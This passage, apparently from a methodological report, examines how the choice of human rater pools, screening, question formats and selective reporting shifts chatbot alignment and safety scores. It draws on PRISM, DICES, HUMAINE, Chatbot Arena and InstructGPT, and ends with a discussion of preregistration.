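In some of the studies of moral advice, people judged a model's answers instead of giving their own. Developers use such judgments to train chatbots, rank them and decide whether their replies are safe. The alignment score based on these judgments is a share of votes or an average rating.

### The PRISM panel

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected judgments of chatbot responses from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Earlier panels were often very small. In an early dataset by Bai and colleagues, 28 US residents gave more than 80% of the feedback.

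Kirk and colleagues recruited all 1,500 participants through Prolific in late 2023 and required fluent English. For the United States and Britain, they aimed for samples that match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they capped the number of places per country so that a few countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. The caps couldn't make up for places where Prolific had few or no workers. All of its eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, and the Asian group consists of 60 people born in 15 countries. Only 18 participants lived in Asia outside the Middle East, so most of those 60 had emigrated.

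Participants first answered a survey about themselves. They then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models, instructed to use at most 50 words, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

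To rank the models, the team turned these ratings into contests. One answer beat another if its rating was more than five points higher, and smaller gaps counted as ties. The ranking method then imagines a walk from model to model. At each step, the walk picks one of the other 20 models at random as a challenger and may move to it:

probability of moving from model A to model B = (1/20) × share of contests between A and B that B won

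Otherwise the walk stays at the current model. A model's score is the share of time a very long walk spends at that model, so a model scores well by beating other strong models.

### Keeping one region's ratings

When Kirk and colleagues kept only the ratings from American participants, Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower than it did with all participants. Llama-7b fell seven places with only Asian participants, and mistral-7b rose seven with only African participants. Developers have since replaced these models, so their exact rankings are now only of historical interest, but it still matters whether such shifts reflect differences between regions or just the smaller number of raters.

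The model ranking based on all participants used 1,246 people and 35,320 contests, or 168 for each pair of models. The next table scales these contest counts down to each region's share of participants. The margin is the 95% margin of error for a model's average win rate.

| Ratings kept | People | Contests per pair of models | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,246 | 168 | ±1.7 |
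| Born in the United States | 338 | 46 | ±3.2 |
| Born in Africa | 118 | 16 | ±5.5 |
| Born in Asia | 60 | 8 | ±7.7 |

These figures are optimistic because some people in each region did not qualify for the ranking, and because the margins treat all contests as independent even though one conversation can supply six of them.

Kirk and colleagues also drew random panels of 100 people, 1,000 times over, and found that the top ten models were hard to tell apart. The African group is about that size and the Asian group is smaller, so a random panel might well have shifted a model by seven places too. The reported shifts were also selected for size. There are 189 possible shifts across 21 models and nine regions, and the team displayed each model's largest rise and largest fall. The African and Asian shifts therefore can't be taken as evidence of regional taste. The American shift is based on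 more people, but Kirk and colleagues give it without a confidence interval. A fair test would draw many random panels of 338 people from the whole sample and count how often palm-2 drops four places or more.

Even a statistically reliable shift in model rankings could come from the topics people discussed. Participants chose their own topics, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Topic affects the rankings, since zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite.

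The team then tested how well a model chosen by one group suits everyone else. They drew panels of 100 from the American sample, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and looked at how the other participants had rated that model. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than the choices of representative panels did. All-white panels seemed to do slightly better than representative panels did for the sample as a whole, but worse for its non-white members. Even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared.

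### Chatbot Arena's visitors

Chatbot Arena, a website now better known as LMArena, ranks models by the votes of anyone who visits. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Kirk and colleagues describe the users as a narrow community that favors coding and other practical tasks. The votes include no demographic information, so researchers can't reweight them to match a national population.

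Fourteen models appeared in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. To check for sampling noise, Kirk and colleagues drew 80 contests per pair of models from each source, ranked the models, and repeated this 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with Chatbot Arena's visitors, and some open models, such as zephyr-7b, did significantly better.

It is much less clear that the difference between the two groups of raters caused the difference in rankings. PRISM's participants were paid, discussed values and controversies, and saw answers of about 50 words, while many of Chatbot Arena's visitors wanted help with code. PRISM also examined whether features of the answers might explain the ratings. A refusal lowered an answer's rating by about 9 points out of 100, and a phrase such as "As an AI" lowered it by about 2, but all the features together explained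 only 6% of the variation in ratings. To isolate the effect of the population, researchers would need both groups to judge the same answers.

### How a safety label depends on the panel

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had many raters judge the same conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per item. One part of DICES has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 raters from the United States and India. In the other part, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers of these raters across three age groups and four ethnic groups, and later removed 19 for careless work, leaving 104.

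Raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, covering harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question, "unsure" if they had no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise. By this rule, 33% of the verdicts were "unsafe". *GRASP* (2023), a later analysis of group disagreement in the same data, kept the rule.

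The rule magnifies small differences between raters. If a rater has a chance p of answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others, then

chance of an "unsafe" verdict = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance is 33% with p = 2.5% and 56% with p = 5%. Real answers are correlated, so the true effect is smaller. The chance also rises with the length of the form. The 990 conversations came with 24 questions, which would raise the 33% to 46% for the same rater.

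In-house safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The crowd called 30% of the conversations safe and the experts called them unsafe, while the reverse was true for 4%. The chatbot's safety rate on these conversations is therefore 26 percentage points higher by the crowd's labels than by the experts'. The team chose provocative conversations, so neither set of labels shows how often the chatbot is safe in ordinary use.

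The choice of raters can change whether a single reply is labeled safe. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict human answers, reproduces one of the 990 conversations. The user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Some raters might find this harmless and others manipulative. Suppose, as an invented example, that 35% of American raters and 55% of Indian raters call it unsafe. By majority vote, the reply is safe in the United States and unsafe in India. If the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, 45% call it unsafe, so it is labeled safe.

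Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies. Nearly everyone agrees that 60 are safe and 15 are unsafe, and the other 25 split raters as this one does. The table shows the chatbot's safety rate under three rules for labelling a reply "unsafe".

| "Unsafe" if this share of raters object | American raters | Indian raters | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| More than 40% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
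| More than 50% | 85% | 60% | 85% |

The choice of rater group changes the result only when the threshold falls between the two groups' rates of objection. At a 30% threshold, the choice of country makes no difference. If a company requires a safety rate of 80% and uses a majority rule, the chatbot passes with American raters and fails with Indian ones.

The choice of panel can also change which of two chatbots ranks higher. Suppose a rival chatbot has 70 safe replies, 10 contested ones and 20 unsafe ones. By majority vote, the original chatbot scores higher with Americans (85% to 80%), but the rival scores higher with Indians (70% to 60%).

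### Groups and the people in them

The 23 Black raters among the 104 supplied 8,050 ratings. Treating these as 8,050 independent observations would give their average rate of "unsafe" verdicts a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is far too small. Some raters are strict and others lenient, and rating more conversations doesn't average this out. For a group in which everyone rates the same number of items,

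variance of the group's rate = (variance between raters / number of raters) + (variance within raters / number of ratings)

If we assume that raters' personal rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for 23 raters is about 4.2 points. A gap between these raters and the 25 white raters would then have to exceed about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Results for single conversations are even less certain. When a group of 23 is almost evenly divided over one reply, the 95% margin on its vote is about 20 points in each direction, so its majority label is close to random.

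In 40 cases in PRISM, at least two people happened to rate exactly the same answer to the same message, and their ratings were on average 35 points apart. Eight participants rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" anywhere from 21 to 100. When one person rated two identical answers, the ratings differed by only about 6 points, though the answers usually appeared side by side, which makes it easy to be consistent. Imprecise use of the slider clearly doesn't explain most of the disagreement between people, but region or age group may explain very little of it either.

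Multilevel models help separate differences between groups from variation among individual raters. They estimate how much raters vary within a group and pull the estimates for small groups towards the average. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used this method on 1,340 conversations, the same number as in the two parts of DICES combined. Ethnicity, gender and age affected safety ratings in combination, as did the severity of the harm. A gap between women and men may therefore appear in one ethnic group or at one level of harm and not in another, so a statement such as "women are stricter than men" would be too simple.

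Another check is to repeat the study with new raters. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes a team that had 96 people rate 990 conversations. Four months later, the team recruited another 96 people, only 19 of whom had taken part before. A gap between groups that appears in both rounds is unlikely to come from a few unusual individuals.

Filtering out careless raters can also remove people with real minority views, but keeping careless raters can make inattention look like a minority view. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models each DICES rater's personal idea of safety. It reports that demographic groups have different priorities and that majority voting suppresses some views. For example, some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or contradicting the user, a coherent position that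 a majority label hides. However, the paper describes its data as the ratings of all 123 people, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. If those 19 remained in the analysis, some of the unusual views could reflect inattention.

Dividing a panel more finely makes the problem worse. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had raters from 30 demographic groups, each defined by a combination of three traits, judge 1,000 images from text-to-image models together with their prompts. The 31,980 responses amount to about one per group for each image. That is enough to compare how strict the groups are on average, but not to show how a group would label a particular image, since a single rater then represents the whole group. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

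### Newer panels

A panel can only choose between the answers it sees. If every candidate answer takes the same view, the ratings don't reveal which raters would have preferred a different one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, examines this stage of preference collection and argues that standard methods make some preferences impossible to learn. It offers the dataset for training models that represent more of these preferences, but does not recommend that models satisfy every one. Recruiting a more diverse panel may therefore change alignment scores little if the candidate answers are all alike.

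HUMAINE is the largest recent panel for ranking chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and supplied the participants. They criticize Chatbot Arena for relying on self-selected users and recommend demographically balanced panels, which Prolific sells. But Prolific's workers also select themselves when they sign up, and balancing them by age, ethnicity and politics doesn't change that. The team released the data, so others can check the analysis.

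Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once, on any topic, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. This produced 119,890 judgments from just under 24,000 comparisons, about one per participant, so a few unusual raters can't dominate a group as they can in DICES.

The statistical model gives every chatbot a general skill, θ, and an adjustment, u, which adds up the effects of the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Chatbot i's advantage over chatbot j with a given rater is

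(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

A chatbot is more likely to win within a group of raters when its skill plus that group's adjustment is higher than its rival's. A group reverses the order of two chatbots only when the difference in its adjustments outweighs the difference in skill. Close rivals therefore swap places far more easily than distant ones, as they did in the European Social Survey. Petrova and colleagues weighted the groups by census figures to get the overall ranking.

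Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, though newer models have since overtaken it. Ratings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, who ranked Gemini first. In Britain, Magistral ranked second in the youngest group and tenth in the oldest.

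The general finding about age is fairly solid. The statistical model starts from the assumption that group effects are small, and it estimates separately how much preferences vary by age, ethnicity and politics. Preferences still varied most by age. The average of 2.8 places is harder to interpret, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in skill can move one of them several places.

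The reversal between Magistral and Gemini is less certain than the overall age effect. Petrova and colleagues report intervals for the overall scores but not for the ranks within age groups. Each of the 22 groups they recruited supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so each group averaged only five to seven comparisons per pair, although the team's software assigned more of them to closely matched models. The reversal is plausible, since Magistral's standing fell as raters' age rose in both countries, but it hasn't yet been tested separately.

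Such a test has to allow for how many comparisons it makes. With 378 pairs of models and three pairs of age groups, there are 1,134 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, a test at the usual 5% level would find about 57 "significant" disagreements. A stricter test would count a reversal only if the two age groups, tested separately, significantly preferred different models. By chance this happens with probability 2 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1.4 times in 1,134 comparisons.

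Without a rule like this, noise can pass for disagreement between populations. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how often two groups of LMArena users favour opposite models in a pair, and reports substantial differences. But if two models are equally good, the majorities in two groups will favour opposite models about half the time, so the measure needs a comparison with randomly formed groups. The paper also analyses a later release of HUMAINE, limited to 15 models, in which one ethnic group has 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models.

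HUMAINE's results also concern overall preference more than values. "Trust, Ethics & Safety" was the closest of the four narrower qualities to value alignment, but participants declared a tie on it in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when judging which chatbot was better overall. Most of the conversations were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, which seldom give a chatbot the chance to behave badly. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing this quality in scenarios designed for it, such as sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice.

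## How a favourable group can produce a favourable claim

Petrova and colleagues stated where their raters lived and how they recruited them. Many alignment papers omit these details, so readers may not notice when a good score comes from a favourable group.

### What alignment papers disclose

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Andrew Smart and five colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and answered thirteen questions about each. By their count, 91% of the papers named no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of human raters, which was usually below 100.

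The team found the papers by snowball sampling, starting from four highly cited papers on training AI systems. They collected 576 papers that cite these four and dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing. This method finds work that the field reads, but it favours papers similar to the first four. Researchers who compare models with opinion surveys have less reason to cite a paper about training, so the sample probably contains too few of the studies that name a population.

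The 91% also combines papers that make different kinds of claims. A team that proposes a new training algorithm may test it on someone else's dataset and make no claim about whose values the model shares. Leaving out the group matters less there than in a paper that declares a model aligned with human values.

Two annotators read each paper. The team puts their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of its own agreement table average about 70%. Raw agreement can also look better than it is. If nearly all papers belong in one category, two careless annotators will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

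κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The table gives kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for the three questions that concern the reference population.

| Question about the paper | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state whose values it means? | 80.1% | 0.302 | 0.219 |
| Whose values are they? | 86.8% | 0.299 | 0.000 |
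| How large is the rater pool? | 63.7% | 0.056 | 0.348 |

The annotators agreed on the size of the rater pool little more often than chance would predict, as measured by kappa, although a reader can look this up. They may have understood the question differently from one another, for example when a paper reused ratings that another team had collected.

The finding that 77% of the papers with human raters omitted the number of raters is hard to reconcile with the 29 papers that gave one. If those 29 are the remaining 23%, about 126 papers used human raters, but the sample has only 94. Even if all 94 had used them, only 65, or 69%, would have omitted the number. One possible cause is that the team's charts pool the answers of all annotators, so the percentages may count answers rather than papers.

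The 91% figure is also imprecise. Even if every paper on which the annotators disagreed had in fact named a group, about 70% of all the papers would still have named none.

### The labelers behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), one of the four starting papers, discloses a great deal about its raters. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The team then trained a second model to predict these rankings and rewarded GPT-3 for outputs the second model rated highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to train chatbots.

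Candidates for the job took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality. The researchers did the same tasks and measured how often the candidates agreed with them, aiming for at least 75% agreement on each. They also graded the candidates' replies to delicate requests and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective, but it favoured people who shared the researchers' judgments.

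Testing whether labelers agree with researchers grew out of a concern for quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which labelers picked one of four outputs. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the paid labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) later reported that its labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). But an agreement test can't distinguish a mistake from a difference of opinion. A labeler who disagrees with researchers by preferring a summary that omits the main point has probably made a mistake, while one who disagrees about whether a joke about religion is offensive may hold a different opinion.

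The screening probably made little difference to the headline result, that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues repeated their evaluations with a second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data. This group also preferred InstructGPT, at about the same rate.

The check is less informative about values. InstructGPT's lead was so large that a modest change in the raters could hardly have reversed it, and the second group came from the same labour market. Only about 1% of the prompts in the data for ranking outputs asked for a moral judgment, and people who disagree about a moral question such as abortion can still agree that GPT-3 failed to write the story they had asked for.

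Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not with human values in any broader sense. They acknowledged that their own instructions had shaped the labelers' choices, and that most labelers were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They were less exact in the abstract, where they referred to "human evaluations" without describing the humans and called the method promising for aligning language models "with human intent".

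### Routes from a pool to a claim

Screening is one of several ways in which the choice of people can improve a score. The following invented example shows how much each can contribute. A company asks its chatbot 100 yes-or-no moral questions and scores it by the average share of people who give the same answer. On 60 questions there is a consensus, and 95% of people answer as the chatbot does. The other 40 divide the population into two equal camps. People in camp A always give the chatbot's answer and people in camp B never do. If camp A makes up a share w of the rater pool, then

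score = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × w = 0.57 + 0.4w

The company calls the chatbot "aligned" at a score of 0.80 or more, which it reaches once w is at least 57.5%.

| Decision | Camp A's share of the pool | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a random sample of the population | 50% | 0.77 |
| Reuse a dataset from a website that camp A visits more | 80% | 0.89 |
| Recruit on a platform where camp A is overrepresented | 65% | 0.83 |
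| Drop raters who often disagree with the researchers | 100% | 0.97 |
| Choose weights that count camp A more | 60% | 0.81 |
| Keep only the questions with a consensus | 50% | 0.95 |

The chatbot fails with a random sample and passes after any one of the other five decisions, although its answers never change.

The easiest way to find a favourable group is to choose among existing datasets. The human answers are already public, so a team can score its model against ten populations in an afternoon and then decide which to mention. In the European Social Survey, switching from Bulgarian to Swedish respondents raised the ten models' average score by about 0.09.

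A team that recruits its own raters can't see their answers in advance, but it can guess them fairly well. Published studies have repeatedly found that language models best match people in rich, English-speaking or Western European countries. If the team recruits only fluent English speakers through a paid website, it will probably get a favourable pool, even if convenience is its only motive.

Dropping raters for inattention is ordinary practice, but dropping them for disagreement is circular. Suppose that the company's researchers belong to camp A and reject anyone who agrees with them on less than 75% of the questions. A typical person in camp A agrees with a researcher on about 94% of them, and a typical person in camp B on about 54%. The rule therefore removes nearly all of camp B, although the researchers may believe that they are removing careless people. (The 75% is borrowed from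 InstructGPT's screening test, but OpenAI's test had different questions, and nothing suggests that it removed a whole camp in this way.)

Teams sometimes drop questions that divide raters because a split can indicate bad wording. But this also removes the questions on which populations differ, which makes the result look more robust than it is. In the example, the chatbot would then score 0.95 with each camp, and the company could announce that it had tested the chatbot against both camps and found it aligned with everyone.

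Weights usually make less difference, but they can change the result in a close case. For example, camp A might make up 60% of the weighted pool when each country counts equally, but 50% when countries are weighted by population. Only the equal weights would then produce a pass.

The last route leaves the score alone and changes the words. A team writes "40 contractors" in the methods section, "human raters" in the summary and "people" in the press release. Each step sounds like ordinary shorthand, but the final claim is about a much larger group. Buyers may then rely on it. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models for access to its archives on the strength of Anthropic's claim of value alignment, which nobody had independently evaluated. (They cite an article by one of their own co-authors.)

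### The best of several pools

Suppose a company scores its model with K rater pools and publishes only the highest score. If the scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the published score will on average be

expected best score = μ + σ × e(K)

where

e(K) = K × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The formula adds up every way one pool can score z while the other K − 1 pools score less.

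| Number of pools tried | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The gain grows quickly at first and then slowly. A company that tries three pools gets more than half of the gain it would get from trying ten.

If the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.04, the highest score among ten pools will average about 0.81. Any one pool has about an 11% chance of reaching the 0.80 needed for a favourable verdict, but the chance that at least one of ten does is about 67%.

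Rankings are even easier to influence when two models are about equally good. Each pool then has a 50% chance of favouring the company's model, so the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. A rival could just as easily find a pool that favours its own model.

Real pools are not independent. They usually answer the same questions and agree on many of them, so a model that does well with Americans will tend to do well with Canadians. To see the effect, divide each pool's score into a part that all pools share, C, and a part of its own, P. If every two pools have a correlation of ρ,

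score = μ + σ × [√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × P]

A company can choose a pool with a high P, but C is the same for every pool. The average gain therefore shrinks to σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(K). With a correlation of 0.8, the gain from ten pools falls from 1.54 to 0.69 standard deviations. The best score in the example would then average about 0.78, below the threshold.

In this formula, σ includes uncertainty about how well the model does across all pools. The spread between pools for a single model already excludes that uncertainty, so it needs no further correction. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0315 across the countries in the European Social Survey. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest score among ten randomly drawn countries would be almost 0.05 above the mean on average.

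The calculation assumes that pools are chosen at random. A company that knows whose values its model matches can get a higher score by choosing those people deliberately.

### Changing the test as well as the people

Companies can also choose how to ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its label. These changes often moved a model's average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers.

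The effect also appeared beyond direct questions about values. Khan and colleagues had models rate cover letters that expressed different cultural attitudes. For letters about long-term and short-term orientation, the average rating ranged from 2.92 to 3.74 depending on the role the model had to play, and was lowest when the model played a job applicant.

Khan and colleagues then asked whether someone could design a test to get a desired result. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. That study made the model choose between two options, so Khan and colleagues added a neutral one. GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed it, the unequal preferences returned. Most of Bigman and Gray's human participants had likewise chosen equal treatment when offered that option.

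Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal preferences came mainly from the forced choice. That is plausible, but the model may also have learned to answer delicate questions neutrally without treating people equally when it makes decisions. Neither format can show which explanation is right. Someone could therefore choose the format that allows neutral answers to present GPT-4o as fair, or the forced choice to present it as biased, and report the results accurately in either case.

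The choice of topics can also produce a favourable claim. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only a few cultural dimensions and found that these groups were hardly better than chance at predicting the groups based on all the dimensions, whether they used people's answers or the models'. So if a model matches Brazilians well on attitudes to authority, that is weak evidence that it matches them well on attitudes to risk.

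All of these experiments varied the test and not the population, so they don't measure how much a different group of people would change a score. But the two kinds of choice multiply. Four formats and ten pools give a company 40 scores to choose from. If these were independent, the best would average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for ten pools in a single format. (Forty scores from the same model would be far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller.)

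### Private scores on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, although it concerns the choice of models, not raters. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model there under other names and then publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

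The arithmetic is the same as for rater pools and has the same weakness, because the gain depends on σ. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports conflicting gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the table above, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the second about 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it.

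Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. A 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. The strategy works because scores vary by chance and a company can keep the highest one. With a standard error of about 11 points, the better of two identical copies will on average score about 6 points too high.

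LMArena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software blogger, found this reply disappointing because a company can test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

LMArena argues that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote. This argument works for luck, because fresh votes will pull a lucky score back towards its true value, but not for a favourable rater pool. If Americans like a model more than Indians do, a second sample of Americans will probably confirm the high score. The margin of error will shrink, but the score will still be wrong for Indians, and only raters from a different population can reveal this.

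A company can also fit a model to the raters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. Singh and colleagues tested a related possibility by adding data from Chatbot Arena to a model's training. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would have changed. (By April 2026, Arena, as the site was then called, required companies to confirm in writing that the version they test is the one they intend to release.)

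Singh and colleagues could count Meta's versions because each had appeared on a public website. If a company hires five panels and publishes the results of one, outsiders can't tell how many it hired. Neither Singh and colleagues, nor Khan and colleagues, nor Smart and colleagues document a company that scored a model with several rater pools and hid the less favourable results. The closest documented case is InstructGPT's screening test, in which the team selected raters partly because they agreed with the team. But the team had a different purpose, disclosed what it had done, and checked its results with people it had not screened.

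### When a narrow pool is legitimate

Every alignment score needs a human reference group, and the broadest group isn't always the best. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that their method could align a model with a particular group for a particular use. They did not claim that their labelers were the right people to set the standard, and they thought it impossible to train a system that suits everyone at once.

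If the chatbot in the invented example serves only people in camp A, its score of 0.97 with them is the relevant one, and the 0.77 with the whole population would be misleading. A hospital in Osaka choosing an assistant for its nurses learns more from 50 Japanese nurses than from 5,000 people in 50 countries. The 50 nurses are a better sample of the target population, provided the published claim is about nurses in Japan.

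It isn't always obvious who the users are. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts for ranking and reinforcement learning from OpenAI's customers, many of whom were building products for other people. A customer may want a chatbot that keeps people on a website as long as possible, which those people may not want. For most of the project, OpenAI had also picked its customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. People who never use the system may also be affected, such as patients whose nurses consult an assistant.

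The right weight for a group can also differ from its share of the population. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mostly affects a minority, the preferences of labelers from that minority might deserve more weight. This would change the score, but the reason for it is how the text is used, and that reason would apply whether the score rose or fell.

Labelers whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreement with its researchers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The test with unscreened contractors gives some support to a wider claim about English-speaking online workers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence did not show alignment with human values in general.

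A claim can name its pool accurately and still mislead. If a company has users in ten countries and its chatbot passes only in Canada, readers of "Our chatbot is aligned with our users in Canada" will not suspect that it failed in the other nine. The same sentence would be fair if the company sold the chatbot only in Canada, or if it had chosen Canada for a reason unrelated to the results and had tested no other country. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the company reports every pool it tried or recorded its choice before it saw the scores.

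## Can preregistration prevent the choice of a favourable population?

By preregistering its choice of raters before it sees any scores, a company can show that it didn't pick them for their answers. This only works if the company couldn't have known the scores when it registered, which is often hard to guarantee with alignment scores.

### How preregistration works, and its record

To preregister a study, a researcher records the hypothesis, the sample, the rules for excluding people, the main outcome and the statistical tests on a website such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework before collecting data. The site dates the plan, and readers can later compare it with the published study. The researcher may still run other analyses, as long as the paper identifies them as unplanned. If the plan settles all four choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated, and the researcher follows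 it, the rate of false positives falls from 61% back to 5%.

Medicine has the longest experience with preregistration. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now lists more than half a million studies, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials on heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Trials may also have changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

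Researchers don't always keep to a registered plan. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had originally specified, and found misreporting in 58. In psychology, many plans are too vague to check. In *Ensuring the Quality and Specificity of Preregistrations* (2020), Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues compared 53 plans written on a detailed form with 53 written on a nearly blank one. The detailed form ruled out more choices, but neither form ruled out all. The people who coded the plans agreed on the number of hypotheses in only 14% of cases.

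The evidence that preregistration reduces inflated results is mixed. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and cites three papers. One of them, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. But preregistration alone may not explain this gap, because journals also review the plan for a Registered Report and agree to publish the study whatever the result, which removes the temptation to shelve a disappointing study. Another of the three, *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024), contradicts Vaccaro's claim. It compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found that the preregistered studies had larger samples, but neither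 smaller effects nor fewer positive results. Registering a plan may therefore do little unless somebody also checks it and guarantees publication.

### Proposals for AI research

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) brought preregistration to machine learning. Researchers in this field already judge a model on test data that they hold back until the end, but they can still choose a version of the problem that makes the model look good. For example, a model that predicts whether a social-media post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts spread that far. A model that uses similar data to predict the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A team that tried both could publish only the near-perfect accuracy.

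Hofman and colleagues split the registration into two parts. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the data and the measure of success. Before opening the test data, they record the finished model and declare any changes. Six PhD students tried this in 90-minute sessions in which they predicted depression among American teenagers from survey answers. The team had to remind several of them to commit to one choice instead of listing options. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data. That would have defeated the purpose of registering unless they reported it, so even people who have just filled in the form may not understand what it forbids.

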